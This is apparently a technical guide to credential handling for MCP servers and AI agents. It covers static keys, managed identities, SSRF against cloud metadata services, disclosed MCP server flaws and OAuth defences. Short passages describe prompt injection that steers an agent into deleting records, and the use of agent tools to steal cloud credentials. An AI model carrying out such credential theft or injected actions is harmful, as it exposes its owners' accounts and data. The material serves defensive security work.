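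The problem comes from sharing the key. If each person gives the agent their own token, GitHub can apply that person's permissions and record the right name, but someone has to create, distribute and replace all of those tokens. Zhou and colleagues note that static keys have no standard procedure for users to sign in, give consent and link their accounts across MCP clients. This is manageable for one developer on her own computer but much harder for a company with thousands of employees.

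### Revoking a key

Owners often leave a key active long after it has leaked. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and 64% still worked. Of the leaked secrets from 2025, 77% still worked. All of these secrets had been exposed on public GitHub, so the percentages can't be applied to keys in general.

GitGuardian's explanation is that replacing a key can break systems that still use the old one. Teams copy keys into build systems, container images and other repositories, and may not know where all the copies are, so leaving the key alone is least likely to cause an outage that day.

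If a key is committed to GitHub, the owner has to revoke it at the service that issued it, because deleting the file leaves the key in the project's history. For a planned replacement, the owner can create a new key, install it everywhere the old one is used, check that it works and then revoke the old one. After a leak, it is usually better to revoke the old key immediately and accept the interruption.

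*Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports that GitHub and other code platforms scan for secrets, and that Google Cloud and Azure can disable a leaked key or notify its owner. The study still found 1,748 working keys for 14 popular services on public web pages.

### Vaults, expiry and narrow permissions

A vault is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form and releases them only to approved programs. The security company Astrix published a tool that fetches a key from AWS Secrets Manager when an MCP server starts and places it in the server's environment. The configuration file then contains no key to steal or upload by accident. But the running server still receives the key, so a malicious server package can steal it. On a personal computer, the operating system's credential store gives similar protection, and Trail of Bits recommends it over plain-text files.

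Kenney and colleagues describe a stricter design in which the agent's code never receives the key. The code names a connection, such as GitHub, and a separate component adds the key after the request has left the agent's environment, but only if the request is going to that connection's approved address.

They tested the design in September 2026 with 16 checks, and all gave the expected result. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, but the key did not appear in the agent's environment variables or in the files they searched. They also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and the replies did not contain the key. The vault is their own company's product, and 16 checks is a small number. They did not test what happens if an approved address redirects the request elsewhere.

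Even a perfect vault doesn't reduce what the key can do. If the key can delete records, a prompt injection may still lead the agent to delete them through the vault. Kenney and colleagues rated the danger of an over-privileged connection at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it. These scores are their judgement, but the small difference is plausible because the backend accepts the same requests either way.

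Expiry dates and regular rotation limit how long a stolen key remains useful. They work well against old copies in backups, logs and code history, but malware that is still on the machine can take the next key.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a leaked key, however it leaks. If Smithery's token had only allowed storing server images, the researchers could not have used it to run commands on thousands of machines. A developer whose agent reads GitHub issues can create a read-only token for one repository. An owner who has time for only one improvement should probably narrow permissions first, because this also limits the damage from the agent's own mistakes. However, some services issue only keys with full access to an account.

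### When a static key is a good choice

Static keys remain popular partly because they are easy to use. The user copies a string into a setting, and the server compares it with the one it expects or looks it up in a list. The developer doesn't need to build a sign-in page or run an authorization server. Some services also offer no alternative. Trail of Bits says that MCP tools ask for keys partly because many backends don't support OAuth.

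In Skverer's October 2025 study, about 53% of servers relied on static keys or tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. He collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README file, which explains how to install the software. About 30% were not real MCP servers. The sample favoured popular projects, and the model couldn't identify the type of credential for another 26.4% of servers, so the true share of static keys could be considerably higher.

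Skverer's 53% and the 29.00% from Zhou and colleagues measure different things, so the lower figure does not show a decline. Skverer mostly counted the credentials that servers, including local ones, use to reach a backend, while Zhou and colleagues counted what remote servers require from clients.

A key also works when nobody is present to sign in. An agent that checks a public weather service at 3 a.m. every night and writes a report needs a credential, but there may be no individual user whose permissions matter. A read-only key with a spending limit suits this job well. If it leaks, the thief can look up the weather until the key reaches its limit or the owner revokes it.

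OAuth tokens can also be stolen. GitGuardian cites the 2025 attack on Salesloft, a sales software company, in which attackers used stored OAuth credentials to reach its customers' systems. A carefully limited key can be safer than an OAuth token with broad permissions. A static key is much harder to justify when several people share an agent but should have different access, or when the only key available gives access to an entire account.

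## Managed identities issued by a cloud platform

Software that runs in the cloud can use a managed identity instead of storing and replacing a static key. The platform controls the machine a program runs on, so it can give the program a short-lived token on request. MCP deployments use managed identities on both hops.

### How a program obtains a token

Suppose an MCP server runs on an Azure virtual machine and reads invoices from Azure Storage. Microsoft's *How managed identities for Azure resources work with Azure virtual machines* describes the setup. When the owner turns on a managed identity, Azure creates an account for the machine in Microsoft Entra and issues a certificate for it, which Azure replaces when necessary. The owner gives the machine's account a role, such as permission to read files in one storage account.

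The MCP server then gets a token as follows:

1. It sends a request to the machine's metadata service, which gives programs information about the machine they run on. Only software on the machine can reach the service's address, `169.254.169.254`.
2. The request names the intended audience, here Azure Storage.
3. The metadata service contacts Entra with the account's certificate, and Entra returns a signed token for that audience.
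4. The MCP server sends the token to Azure Storage, which checks it and the account's roles before returning the invoices.

The request in the first two steps is short:

```http
GET /metadata/identity/oauth2/token?api-version=2018-02-01&resource=https://storage.azure.com/ HTTP/1.1
Host: 169.254.169.254
Metadata: true
```

The request for a token contains no password, because the ability to reach the metadata service takes the place of one. In the sample response in Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM*, the token lasts 3,599 seconds, just under an hour. There is no refresh token, so the program repeats the request when it needs a new access token.

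A system-assigned identity belongs to a single Azure resource, such as a virtual machine, and Azure deletes it along with that resource. A user-assigned identity exists separately, and several machines can share it. Sharing is convenient when many copies of a server do the same job, but a break-in at any one of them exposes the permissions they all use.

### What the receiver checks

Azure Storage checks tokens itself. A developer whose own MCP server accepts them has to add the checks, and Microsoft wrote a guide to this in September 2026. Entra Diff's *Secure a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), on a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reproduces it. The server should verify:

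- the signature, which proves that Entra issued the token and that nobody has altered it
- the issuer and tenant, which identify the login service and the organization
- the audience, which must be the MCP server's own application ID
- the expiry time
- the roles, which determine what the caller may do

The developer can define a role such as `Tools.Execute.All`, and an administrator assigns it to the agent's identity. Entra lists the role in the token, and the server checks for it before running a tool. Separate roles for reading and deleting records let the server control access to individual tools, which server-level authorization cannot do.

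Microsoft advises developers to use a well-tested library for these checks because a mistake could let in unauthorized callers without any visible error. Setup mistakes are easier to notice. Entra issues a token only if the address in the client's request exactly matches the one registered for the server, so even an extra slash at the end makes the request fail.

Microsoft gives different advice about the audience in its Foundry documentation, telling developers to enter the identifier of the downstream service, such as `https://storage.azure.com`, "not the URL of the MCP server itself." This can work when the service hosts the MCP endpoint, because the server and the service are then the same recipient. But if a developer's separate MCP server accepted a storage token and forwarded it to Azure Storage, it would break MCP's rule against accepting tokens meant for other services. That developer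 should register the MCP server as its own audience and give it a managed identity for calling Azure Storage.

### The equivalent in AWS

In AWS, Amazon's cloud, the owner attaches an identity and access management (IAM) role to a virtual machine. The role's policy lists what the machine may do. A program on the machine contacts a metadata service at the same address as in Azure and receives an access key, a secret key and a session token. These credentials are temporary, and AWS supplies new ones before they expire.

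Azure and AWS differ mainly in the audience of their credentials, meaning the services that accept them. An Azure token works for one service, so a thief who copies a storage token cannot use it to open a secrets vault. AWS credentials work for every service that the role's policy covers. Azure's advantage is smaller against an attacker who can keep querying the metadata service, because that attacker can request a token for each service.

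Agents that run outside Azure can also have an Entra identity, and Microsoft has published instructions for those on AWS and Google Cloud.

### Project and agent identities in Foundry

A Foundry project has a managed identity much like a virtual machine's. If a developer chooses this identity for an MCP connection, every agent in the project uses it to authenticate to the server. Microsoft recommends this when all the agents should have the same access or when the server requires a managed identity.

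An agent identity is a type of Entra account for AI agents. Foundry creates it from a blueprint, a record that covers a class of agents, such as a company's sales assistants. Administrators can use the blueprint to apply a sign-in policy to every agent in the class or to disable them all at once.

When an agent with its own identity calls a tool, Agent Service, the part of Foundry that runs agents, exchanges several credentials:

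1. It uses the project's managed identity to authenticate to Entra as the blueprint.
2. Entra issues a token for the particular agent identity.
3. Agent Service exchanges that token for one with the required audience.
4. It sends the new token to the MCP server.

When the developer chooses agent identity, the project's managed identity is still used, but only to authenticate the blueprint. The administrator has to assign the backend roles to the agent identity. Microsoft lists assigning roles to the wrong identity as a common cause of failed tool calls.

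Separate identities also make it easier to work out which agent did what, although investigators may need to look up the agent's identifier first. According to Microsoft, the audit logs don't distinguish agent identities from other types of Entra identity by default. An agent's actions appear under "service principals", the general category for software accounts.

### Which agents still share an identity

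Microsoft originally had a project's unpublished agents share one identity because agents in development usually need similar access, which an administrator could then set up once for all of them.

A shared identity is a drawback when agents need different permissions. Suppose one developer builds an agent that deletes old test files, and the administrator gives the shared identity permission to delete files. A colleague's agent in the same project only answers questions about documents, but it can now delete files too, because Azure Storage checks the roles of the identity in the token and both agents have the same identity. If the second agent misinterpreted a request and tried to delete a file, Azure Storage would allow it.

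Microsoft has since changed this design so that every new agent immediately gets its own identity and blueprint, according to *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience*. Sharing continues only among agents created before the change, which Microsoft calls legacy agents.

| Agent | Agent identity |
|---|---|
| Created under the new model | Its own, from creation |
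| Legacy, unpublished | Shared with the project's other legacy agents |
| Legacy, published as an agent application | Its own, attached to the application |

A developer can't yet upgrade a legacy agent in place and has to create a new one with the same instructions, tools and model settings. The administrator must then assign roles to the new identity, because the old roles don't transfer. The administrator should also remove roles that the shared identity no longer needs, since any remaining legacy agents can still use them.

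In *Foundry Agent App ID keeps changing*, Teixeira (2026) reported that calls from one agent sometimes arrived at an MCP server under the agent's own identity and sometimes under the project's. A Microsoft moderator replied in May 2026 that this was expected during the transition to the new model and suggested accepting both identities. That keeps the agent working, but the server also accepts every other agent that uses the project's identity. The moderator also suggested recreating the agents under the new model, which is better when they need different access.

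### What the mode removes and what remains

With a managed identity, a developer has no long-lived key to paste into a configuration file or upload to GitHub by mistake. The platform rotates credentials, so replacing one doesn't risk an outage in some forgotten system. A token left in a log or backup soon expires.

Microsoft warns that all code running on a virtual machine can request tokens for any managed identity available there. A malicious package inside an MCP server can therefore request a token from the metadata service without having to find a key. If one MCP server handles invoices and another handles payroll on the same machine, either can get tokens for both jobs. Running them on separate machines with separate identities avoids this.

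As with a shared key, everyone who uses the agent acts with the agent's permissions. The MCP server could check the user's permissions separately, but the managed identity's token doesn't identify the user. Foundry can also issue tokens that combine the agent's identity with a user's delegated permissions, but the user has to sign in first.

An attacker without access to the machine may only need to get a program on it to request a token or send one to the wrong address.

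### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a program to fetch an address that the attacker couldn't reach directly. Suppose an MCP server has a tool that downloads a web page from any address and returns its text. An attacker can give the tool the address of the metadata service. The request comes from inside the machine, so the service may answer with credentials, which the tool then returns as if they were the page's text.

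The metadata service is an especially valuable target because it provides working credentials without requiring a password. Its address is also the same on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud machines, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the owner's internal network.

Wiz obtained temporary cloud credentials from a small, unspecified share of exposed servers. It describes one route through tools that fetch a web address or forward a request, and another through language-model agents that can run commands on the server.

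Microsoft's widely available MarkItDown MCP server, which converts documents to Markdown, had the same weakness. In January 2026, researchers found that its conversion tool accepted any address, including internal ones, according to the security company Bishop Fox. On an AWS machine, an attacker could use the tool to get the credentials of the machine's role. The attack worked on machines using IMDSv1, the older version of AWS's metadata service, according to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*.

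### Flaws in cloud companies' own MCP servers

The Azure MCP Server, which lets agents work with Azure resources, obtained its managed identity token properly but could then send it to an attacker. Some of its tools expect an Azure resource identifier. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) explains that an attacker who could interact with the agent could supply a malicious web address instead. The server would send a request to that address and might include the token.

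Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and released fixes in March 2026, in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17. It knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. An attacker would gain only the permissions of the server's managed identity, but these could be extensive for a server that manages cloud resources.

AWS disclosed a similar flaw in July. Its HealthLake MCP Server gives AI assistants access to stores of health records. Long results come in pages, and the server fetches each next page from a web address. AWS's *CVE-2026-15643* (2026) reports that the server didn't check whether this address belonged to HealthLake, so an authenticated user could redirect the request and capture the server's temporary AWS credentials. Version 0.0.14 fixed the flaw.

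The following month, AWS disclosed a flaw in its MCP server for Amazon MQ, a service that passes messages between programs. An attacker could introduce a false hostname into the material the AI application was using, and the MCP server might then send a password or OAuth token to that host. AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) advises owners to install version 2.0.24 and replace the passwords. Until then, a person should check the hostname before approving each connection. The mistake is the same, in that the input determined where the server sent a credential, though the credentials here aren't necessarily cloud identities.

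### Internal addresses in OAuth discovery

A malicious MCP server can also use SSRF against the client. When a client connects to a server that requires OAuth, the server gives it an address for information about the login service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a malicious server can supply an internal address instead. The client fetches that address, and details of the response may reach the attacker through error messages or later requests.

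The danger is greatest when the client runs in a company's cloud, where it may be able to reach the metadata service and internal administration pages. Login services that support client ID metadata documents have a similar problem, because they fetch a URL supplied by an unknown application.

Developers have already made this mistake in released software:

- Spring AI's MCP security library fetched discovery addresses without checking whether they were internal. NVD's *CVE-2026-45609 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, states that the flaw affected only installations with dynamic client registration enabled. Version 0.1.9 fixed it.
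- ToolHive runs each MCP server in an isolated container because it treats every server as untrusted. But it performed OAuth discovery in its own process, outside the container, and followed addresses that the remote server supplied, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026).

### Metadata protections, network rules and narrow roles

Metadata services have some protection against simple SSRF. Azure rejects any token request that lacks the header `Metadata: true`, so an attacker who can choose the address a tool requests but not the headers can't get a token. An ordinary OAuth discovery request can't get one either. IMDSv2, the newer version of AWS's service, requires a program to make a PUT request for a session token before it can read anything. Most tools that download pages send only GET requests, so they can't complete this step. AWS users should therefore turn off the older version.

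These protections don't help if the attacker controls the whole request. An agent that can run commands can also add a header or send a PUT request. The protections also wouldn't have prevented the Azure MCP Server and HealthLake flaws, because those servers obtained their credentials legitimately before sending them to the wrong place.

Network rules can help with both problems. For OAuth discovery, Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that clients accept only HTTPS addresses in production, block private address ranges and apply the same checks to redirects. Requiring HTTPS already excludes the metadata services' usual addresses, which use plain HTTP. Checking a domain name in advance is less reliable, because an attacker can change where the name points between the check and the request. The guidance therefore also suggests routing outgoing requests through an egress proxy, a program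 that blocks forbidden destinations.

A proxy that allows only approved destinations could also have stopped the Azure MCP Server from sending its token to an attacker's website. But the list of approved destinations has to be specific. If it allows every Azure address, an attacker can rent a server in Azure and receive the token there.

The metadata service complicates these rules, because a server with a managed identity has to reach it. Microsoft doesn't support sending metadata requests through a proxy, so they need a direct route. If a tool that fetches web pages runs in the same process, it may be able to use that route too. It is safer to run the tool in a separate container that has no managed identity and can't reach the metadata service. The rules also have to cover the software that manages the containers, as ToolHive's flaw shows.

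A narrow role limits the damage when the other protections fail. For the invoice server, the owner can grant read access to one storage account instead of the whole Azure subscription, which contains all of a team's resources. Someone who steals a token then can't delete the invoices or open another team's files. They can still read every invoice in that storage account, so sensitive records may need a separate storage account and identity.

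The cloud platform has to enforce any limit on access. HealthLake's MCP server has a `--readonly` setting that disables the tools that change records, but AWS warns against relying on it for security. The setting applies only inside the server, so someone who steals the credentials can use them elsewhere with all the role's permissions.

A flaw in the AWS API MCP Server shows that a server's own rules can fail even without a theft. The server runs AWS commands for an AI assistant, and its owner can set a policy that blocks some of them. AWS (2026) disclosed in July that if the policy data failed to load at startup, the server could keep running without checking the policy. The role's IAM permissions still applied, so any command the role didn't allow would have failed.

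## How delegated access with OAuth works

With OAuth, the access token represents the user who signed in, so the MCP server can apply that user's permissions. Getting this token takes more steps than getting one for a managed identity, because a person has to sign in and the client may never have contacted the server.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user asks it to fetch a board presentation from the company's file store, a remote MCP server that the assistant has never used. The messages below show such a connection under the July 2026 specification. They are shortened, with invented addresses and extra line breaks.

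### From the refused request to the tool call

The client first sends an ordinary MCP request without a token, and the server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

The header contains the address of a file about the server, along with the scope (a named permission) that the request needs. If the header has no such address, the client looks for the file at two standard locations on the server's site. The file lists the authorization servers that the MCP server trusts:

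```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.example.com"]
}
```

The client then fetches a second file, this time from the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) lists the addresses to try, because login services publish this file in different places. It contains the addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens, and the features that the service supports:

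```json
{
  "issuer": "https://auth.example.com",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/token",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true,
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true
}
```

Next, the client opens the user's browser at the sign-in address and adds the details of its request:

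```text
https://auth.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=files:read
  &resource=https://mcp.example.com/mcp
  &state=k7Qp2xV9
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The user signs in on the authorization server's own page, which shows the client's name and asks for consent. If the user approves, the authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with an authorization code:

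```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  ?code=AUTHORIZATION_CODE
  &state=k7Qp2xV9
  &iss=https://auth.example.com
```

The address `127.0.0.1` refers to the user's own computer, where the client is waiting for the code. The client checks that `state` matches the value it sent, which links the response to this sign-in. It then exchanges the code for a token in a direct request to the authorization server, so the access token never passes through the browser:

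```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=AUTHORIZATION_CODE
&client_id=https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&resource=https://mcp.example.com/mcp
```

The reply contains the access token and its lifetime in seconds. It may also contain a refresh token, which the client can later use to get new access tokens:

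```json
{
  "access_token": "ACCESS_TOKEN",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "refresh_token": "REFRESH_TOKEN",
  "scope": "files:read"
}
```

The client can now call the tool:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call",
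 "params":{"name":"read_file","arguments":{"path":"board/q3-deck.pptx"}}}
```

The server checks the token and returns the presentation. The user has seen only a sign-in page and a consent page.

If the user later asks the assistant to edit the file, the server can answer with a 403 status code and the scope `files:write`. The client then sends the user back to the authorization server for a token with more permissions. The July revision clarified that the client should include its earlier scopes in this request, so that the new token still lets it read files.

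### PKCE and stolen authorization codes

The authorization code travels through the browser and the operating system, where another program may be able to intercept it. *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) describes how this happened on phones when a malicious app registered for the same type of link as a legitimate app and the phone delivered the code to the malicious one.

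Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) checks that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the sign-in. For each sign-in, the client generates a random string called the code verifier and calculates a code challenge from it:

`code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(code_verifier))`

SHA-256 is a hash function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. BASE64URL encodes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. The client sends the challenge when it opens the browser and keeps the verifier until it redeems the code. The authorization server then hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. A thief who intercepts both the code and the challenge still can't work out the verifier.

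The verifier must be 43 to 128 characters long, and Sakimura and colleagues recommend making it from 32 random bytes. They also define a method called `plain`, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can read the sign-in request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires MCP clients to use the hashed method, `S256`, if they are technically able to, and to stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

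PKCE doesn't stop a malicious program that starts its own sign-in, because that program creates its own verifier and passes the check. To stop it, the user has to recognize the request as suspicious and refuse consent. PKCE also doesn't protect an access token after the exchange, since an MCP server doesn't require the verifier. It also fails if the client sends both the code and the verifier to an attacker, as happens in the mix-up attack described below.

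### Three ways for a client to identify itself

An authorization server needs the client's name, to display on the consent page, and the redirect address where it should send the code. It also needs a reason to trust this information. An August 2025 Model Context Protocol post on client registration gives the example of a malicious program that calls itself Claude Desktop. A user who trusts the name might approve the request and give the program access to their account.

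With prior registration, the client's developer gives these details to the authorization server and receives a client ID, sometimes with a secret. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) tells clients to use prior registration first if they already have an ID for the server. This method suits a company that connects its own assistant to its own MCP servers.

Prior registration doesn't work well in an open ecosystem. A user can paste the address of any MCP server into a client, and the client's developer may never have heard of that server or its login service. The server may not have existed when the developer released the client. Users could register the client themselves, but most would not want to create an OAuth application to try a new tool.

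Dynamic client registration solved this problem by automating the process. The client sends its name and redirect addresses to a registration endpoint and immediately receives an ID. Any client can then connect to any server that supports the method, without prior arrangement between their developers.

This convenience caused problems for authorization server operators. Each installation of a client usually creates its own record, so one person who uses Claude Desktop on Windows and macOS has two, and an administrator may see hundreds or thousands for the same application. The server also has no safe way to tell a client that its ID has expired. Because anyone can write to the registration database without signing in, an attacker could flood it with entries. The server also has no independent way to check the name and redirect addresses that a client submits.

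Client ID metadata documents avoid the registration database. The client's developer publishes a file like this one and uses its web address as the client ID:

```json
{
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
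}
```

The authorization server fetches the file during sign-in. It checks that the ID in the file matches the file's address and that the redirect address in the request is on the list. One file serves every installation of the client.

The authorization server can also use the domain in the address to decide whether to trust a client. A public service can accept any client, while a company can restrict access to clients from a few domains. In *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, Carleton and Parecki (2025) expected this to be useful because there are many more MCP servers than clients, and a server's developer often wants to allow only certain clients.

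The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration because of these advantages. Clients can still use it with authorization servers that don't support metadata documents. Removal is planned for a later version of Model Context Protocol, but the protocol's policy requires at least twelve months' notice, so dynamic registration can't be removed before late July 2027.

The July revision also fixed a problem with dynamic registration. Some login services treat new clients as websites by default and reject redirect addresses on the user's own computer. Clients must now declare whether they are web or native applications, which should prevent many failed sign-ins from desktop and command-line programs.

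Metadata documents don't prove which program is running on the user's computer. A malicious program can use a legitimate client's ID, wait at the same local address and receive the code. The consent page shows the legitimate client's name, so the user is unlikely to notice the impersonation. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge the problem and point out that dynamic registration has it too.

Authorization servers must show the hostname of the redirect address and should display an extra warning if a client uses only local addresses. But the legitimate client would trigger the same warning, so users may learn to ignore it. A stronger defence, which MCP doesn't require, is for the client's developer to run a service that signs a short-lived statement about the client's identity. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), which defines the document format, was still an Internet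 Engineering Task Force draft in its March 2026 version.

### Audience binding

Suppose a company's file store and an outside calendar server both accept tokens from the same login service. An employee signs in to the calendar server, which is malicious. It now has a valid token for that employee and can send it to the file store. If the file store checks only who issued the token, it will return the employee's files.

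MCP prevents this attack by having each server check which server a token was issued for. The client sets the `resource` parameter to the address of the MCP server it wants to use, both when it opens the sign-in page and when it redeems the code. The authorization server records that address in the token as the audience. Each MCP server must reject tokens issued for a different audience, so the file store rejects the calendar token.

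The file store can perform the check in two ways, depending on the type of token. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) distinguishes self-encoded tokens, which contain signed or encrypted information that the file store can read, from reference tokens, which the file store looks up in a database or with the authorization server.

The protection depends on all three programs. Clients must send the `resource` parameter even if the authorization server doesn't support it, but an authorization server that ignores it may issue a token without the right audience. A correctly built file store would then reject its own users. Its developer might turn off the audience check to get the connection working, but the file store would then accept the calendar server's token again.

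Several MCP servers can share one hostname, so the client should give the most specific address it can, such as `https://mcp.example.com/files/mcp`. If it names only the host, a token for one server could be valid at all of them.

### Issuer validation

In a mix-up attack, a malicious authorization server gets the client to send it a code from an honest one. Suppose the employee connects the assistant to a malicious MCP server that has its own authorization server:

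1. The client opens the malicious authorization server's sign-in page.
2. That server redirects the browser to the company's real login service and copies the client's ID and code challenge into the new request.
3. The employee signs in on the company's real page and approves access for a client they recognize.
4. The login service sends a code to the client.
5. The client believes the code came from the malicious server, so it sends the code and verifier there.

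The attacker can now redeem the code at the company's login service. PKCE doesn't help, because the client has handed over the verifier itself.

To prevent this attack, the login service includes its own identifier, `iss`, with the code. The client has recorded which authorization server it chose, and under the July revision it must compare that record with `iss` before sending the code anywhere. Here they don't match, so the client discards the response. The match must be exact, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch.

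The client must also check the recorded identifier when it first fetches the authorization server's metadata. If a metadata file from `attacker.example` gives `honest.example` as its issuer, the client must reject the file. Otherwise, the attacker could pretend to be the company's login service and pass the later check.

According to the Model Context Protocol, mix-up attacks are more common in its ecosystem because one client typically connects to many servers. Another OAuth defence is for the client to use a different redirect address for each authorization server. But, as *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) explains, a client ID metadata document is a fixed file and can't list an address for every authorization server a user might encounter.

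Authorization servers don't yet have to include their identifier, `iss`, in responses. If the chosen server advertised support for `iss`, the client must reject a response without it; otherwise, the client continues. An attacker can avoid this check by not advertising support, so the employee is protected only if the company's real login service sends `iss`. A future revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to make `iss` mandatory.

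### Client credentials stay with their issuer

A client that registered in advance or dynamically may have a secret as well as an ID. If the file store's metadata changes to list a different authorization server, the company may have switched providers, or an attacker may have taken over the file store. If the client sends its old secret to the new server, an attacker running that server can use the secret to impersonate the client at the original authorization server.

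Since July 2026, clients have had to store these credentials under the identifier of the authorization server that issued them and not send them to any other server. If the authorization server changes, a dynamically registered client must register again. A client that registered in advance should show an error, because someone has to arrange a new registration.

Metadata documents don't have this problem when used without a secret, since the ID is already public. However, a client can also prove its identity by signing a statement with a private key. Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* that a malicious authorization server can obtain a statement that an honest one will accept if the client uses the same key with both servers and names the wrong audience. They recommend making the authorization server's issuer identifier the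 only audience. Clients with metadata documents need to take particular care, because they use the same document, and potentially the same key, with every authorization server.

### Signing in to a second service for the user

An MCP server often needs access to the user's account at another service, such as a cloud storage provider. It can't forward the token it received from the client, because that token's audience is the MCP server. Instead, it acts as an OAuth client of the storage provider and asks the user to sign in there. The provider then issues a separate token, which the MCP server has to store.

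Foundry's identity passthrough works in a similar way. A toolbox acts as an MCP server for the agent and as an OAuth client of the tools behind it. Microsoft gives the example of an employee assistant that connects to a private order server and to Work IQ, a service that draws on the employee's Microsoft 365 mail, chats, meetings and documents. Both tools need the identity of the employee making the request.

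Foundry sends the application a consent link for the employee in a message like this:

```json
{
  "type": "oauth_consent_request",
  "consent_link": "https://consent.example.com/login?data=..."
}
```

After the employee approves access, the application sends another request that refers to the earlier response, and the agent continues. Consent applies to one connection in one project, so an employee who uses the same server through a second project has to approve access again.

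Agent Service stores the employee's credentials and uses them only when the agent communicates with that MCP server. The agent's code doesn't handle the tokens, and the employee doesn't need to keep them on a laptop. But this puts many employees' tokens in one place, and the service has to keep each employee's tokens separate.

The store needs to separate tokens by user and by organization, and Microsoft warns that developers who build such a store themselves can easily get this wrong. If a developer saves each token under the name of the tool alone, the first employee's token is stored as "orders". When a second employee asks about orders, the agent uses that token and shows them the first employee's data, without reporting an error. Foundry separates the tokens automatically, although its customers then depend on Microsoft to do it correctly.

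A central OAuth client must also keep track of which tool each sign-in belongs to. Würtele and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious tool exploits confusion between two connections to link the victim's account at an honest service to the attacker's account in the application. The attacker can then use the honest tool as the victim. The risk is greatest on platforms where anyone can add a tool.

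Foundry developers can use an OAuth registration that Microsoft or the server's publisher manages, or supply their own. With their own, they control the permissions but have to enter several addresses correctly. A mistake in the refresh address is easy to miss because the connection works until the first access token expires.

### Stolen tokens compared with stolen keys

OAuth limits the damage from token theft mainly by using two tokens. The client sends the access token to the MCP server with every request, which makes it more exposed, but it usually expires soon. The refresh token normally lasts much longer, but the client sends it only to the authorization server.

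| | Access token | Refresh token | Static key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Usually short, as set by the authorization server | Usually long, and may end after a period without use | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Reach | The server named as its audience, within the token's scopes | New access tokens with the permissions the user approved | Everything the key permits at the service |
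| Revocation | May keep working until it expires | The user or authorization server can revoke it | The owner revokes it and replaces every copy |

If someone breaks into an MCP server, they can collect the access tokens that clients send to it, but not the clients' refresh tokens. If the server signs in to a second service for its users, it may also hold refresh tokens for that service, which the intruder could take.

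A refresh request is short:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=refresh_token
&refresh_token=REFRESH_TOKEN
&client_id=https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json
&resource=https://mcp.example.com/mcp
```

The refresh token is the only secret in this request. A desktop client usually can't keep a secret of its own, because anyone can inspect the installed program. Someone who copies its refresh token can therefore get new access tokens. The authorization server can also require a client that runs on a company's server to authenticate with a secret or private key, in which case the refresh token alone isn't enough.

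For desktop clients, MCP requires refresh token rotation. Each time the client uses a refresh token, the authorization server issues a new one and invalidates the old. If a thief has copied the token, the thief and the client will eventually both try to use it, and the second attempt will fail. The authorization server can't distinguish the thief from the client, so it cancels the whole grant and the user has to sign in again.

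Rotation detects theft only when both the thief and the employee's client use the stolen refresh token. If the employee stops using the assistant, the thief can keep getting new access tokens for as long as the authorization server allows. A lost network reply can also leave a legitimate client with an invalid token. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow an alternative, which ties the refresh token to a cryptographic key held by one installation of the client, so that a thief needs the key as well as the token.

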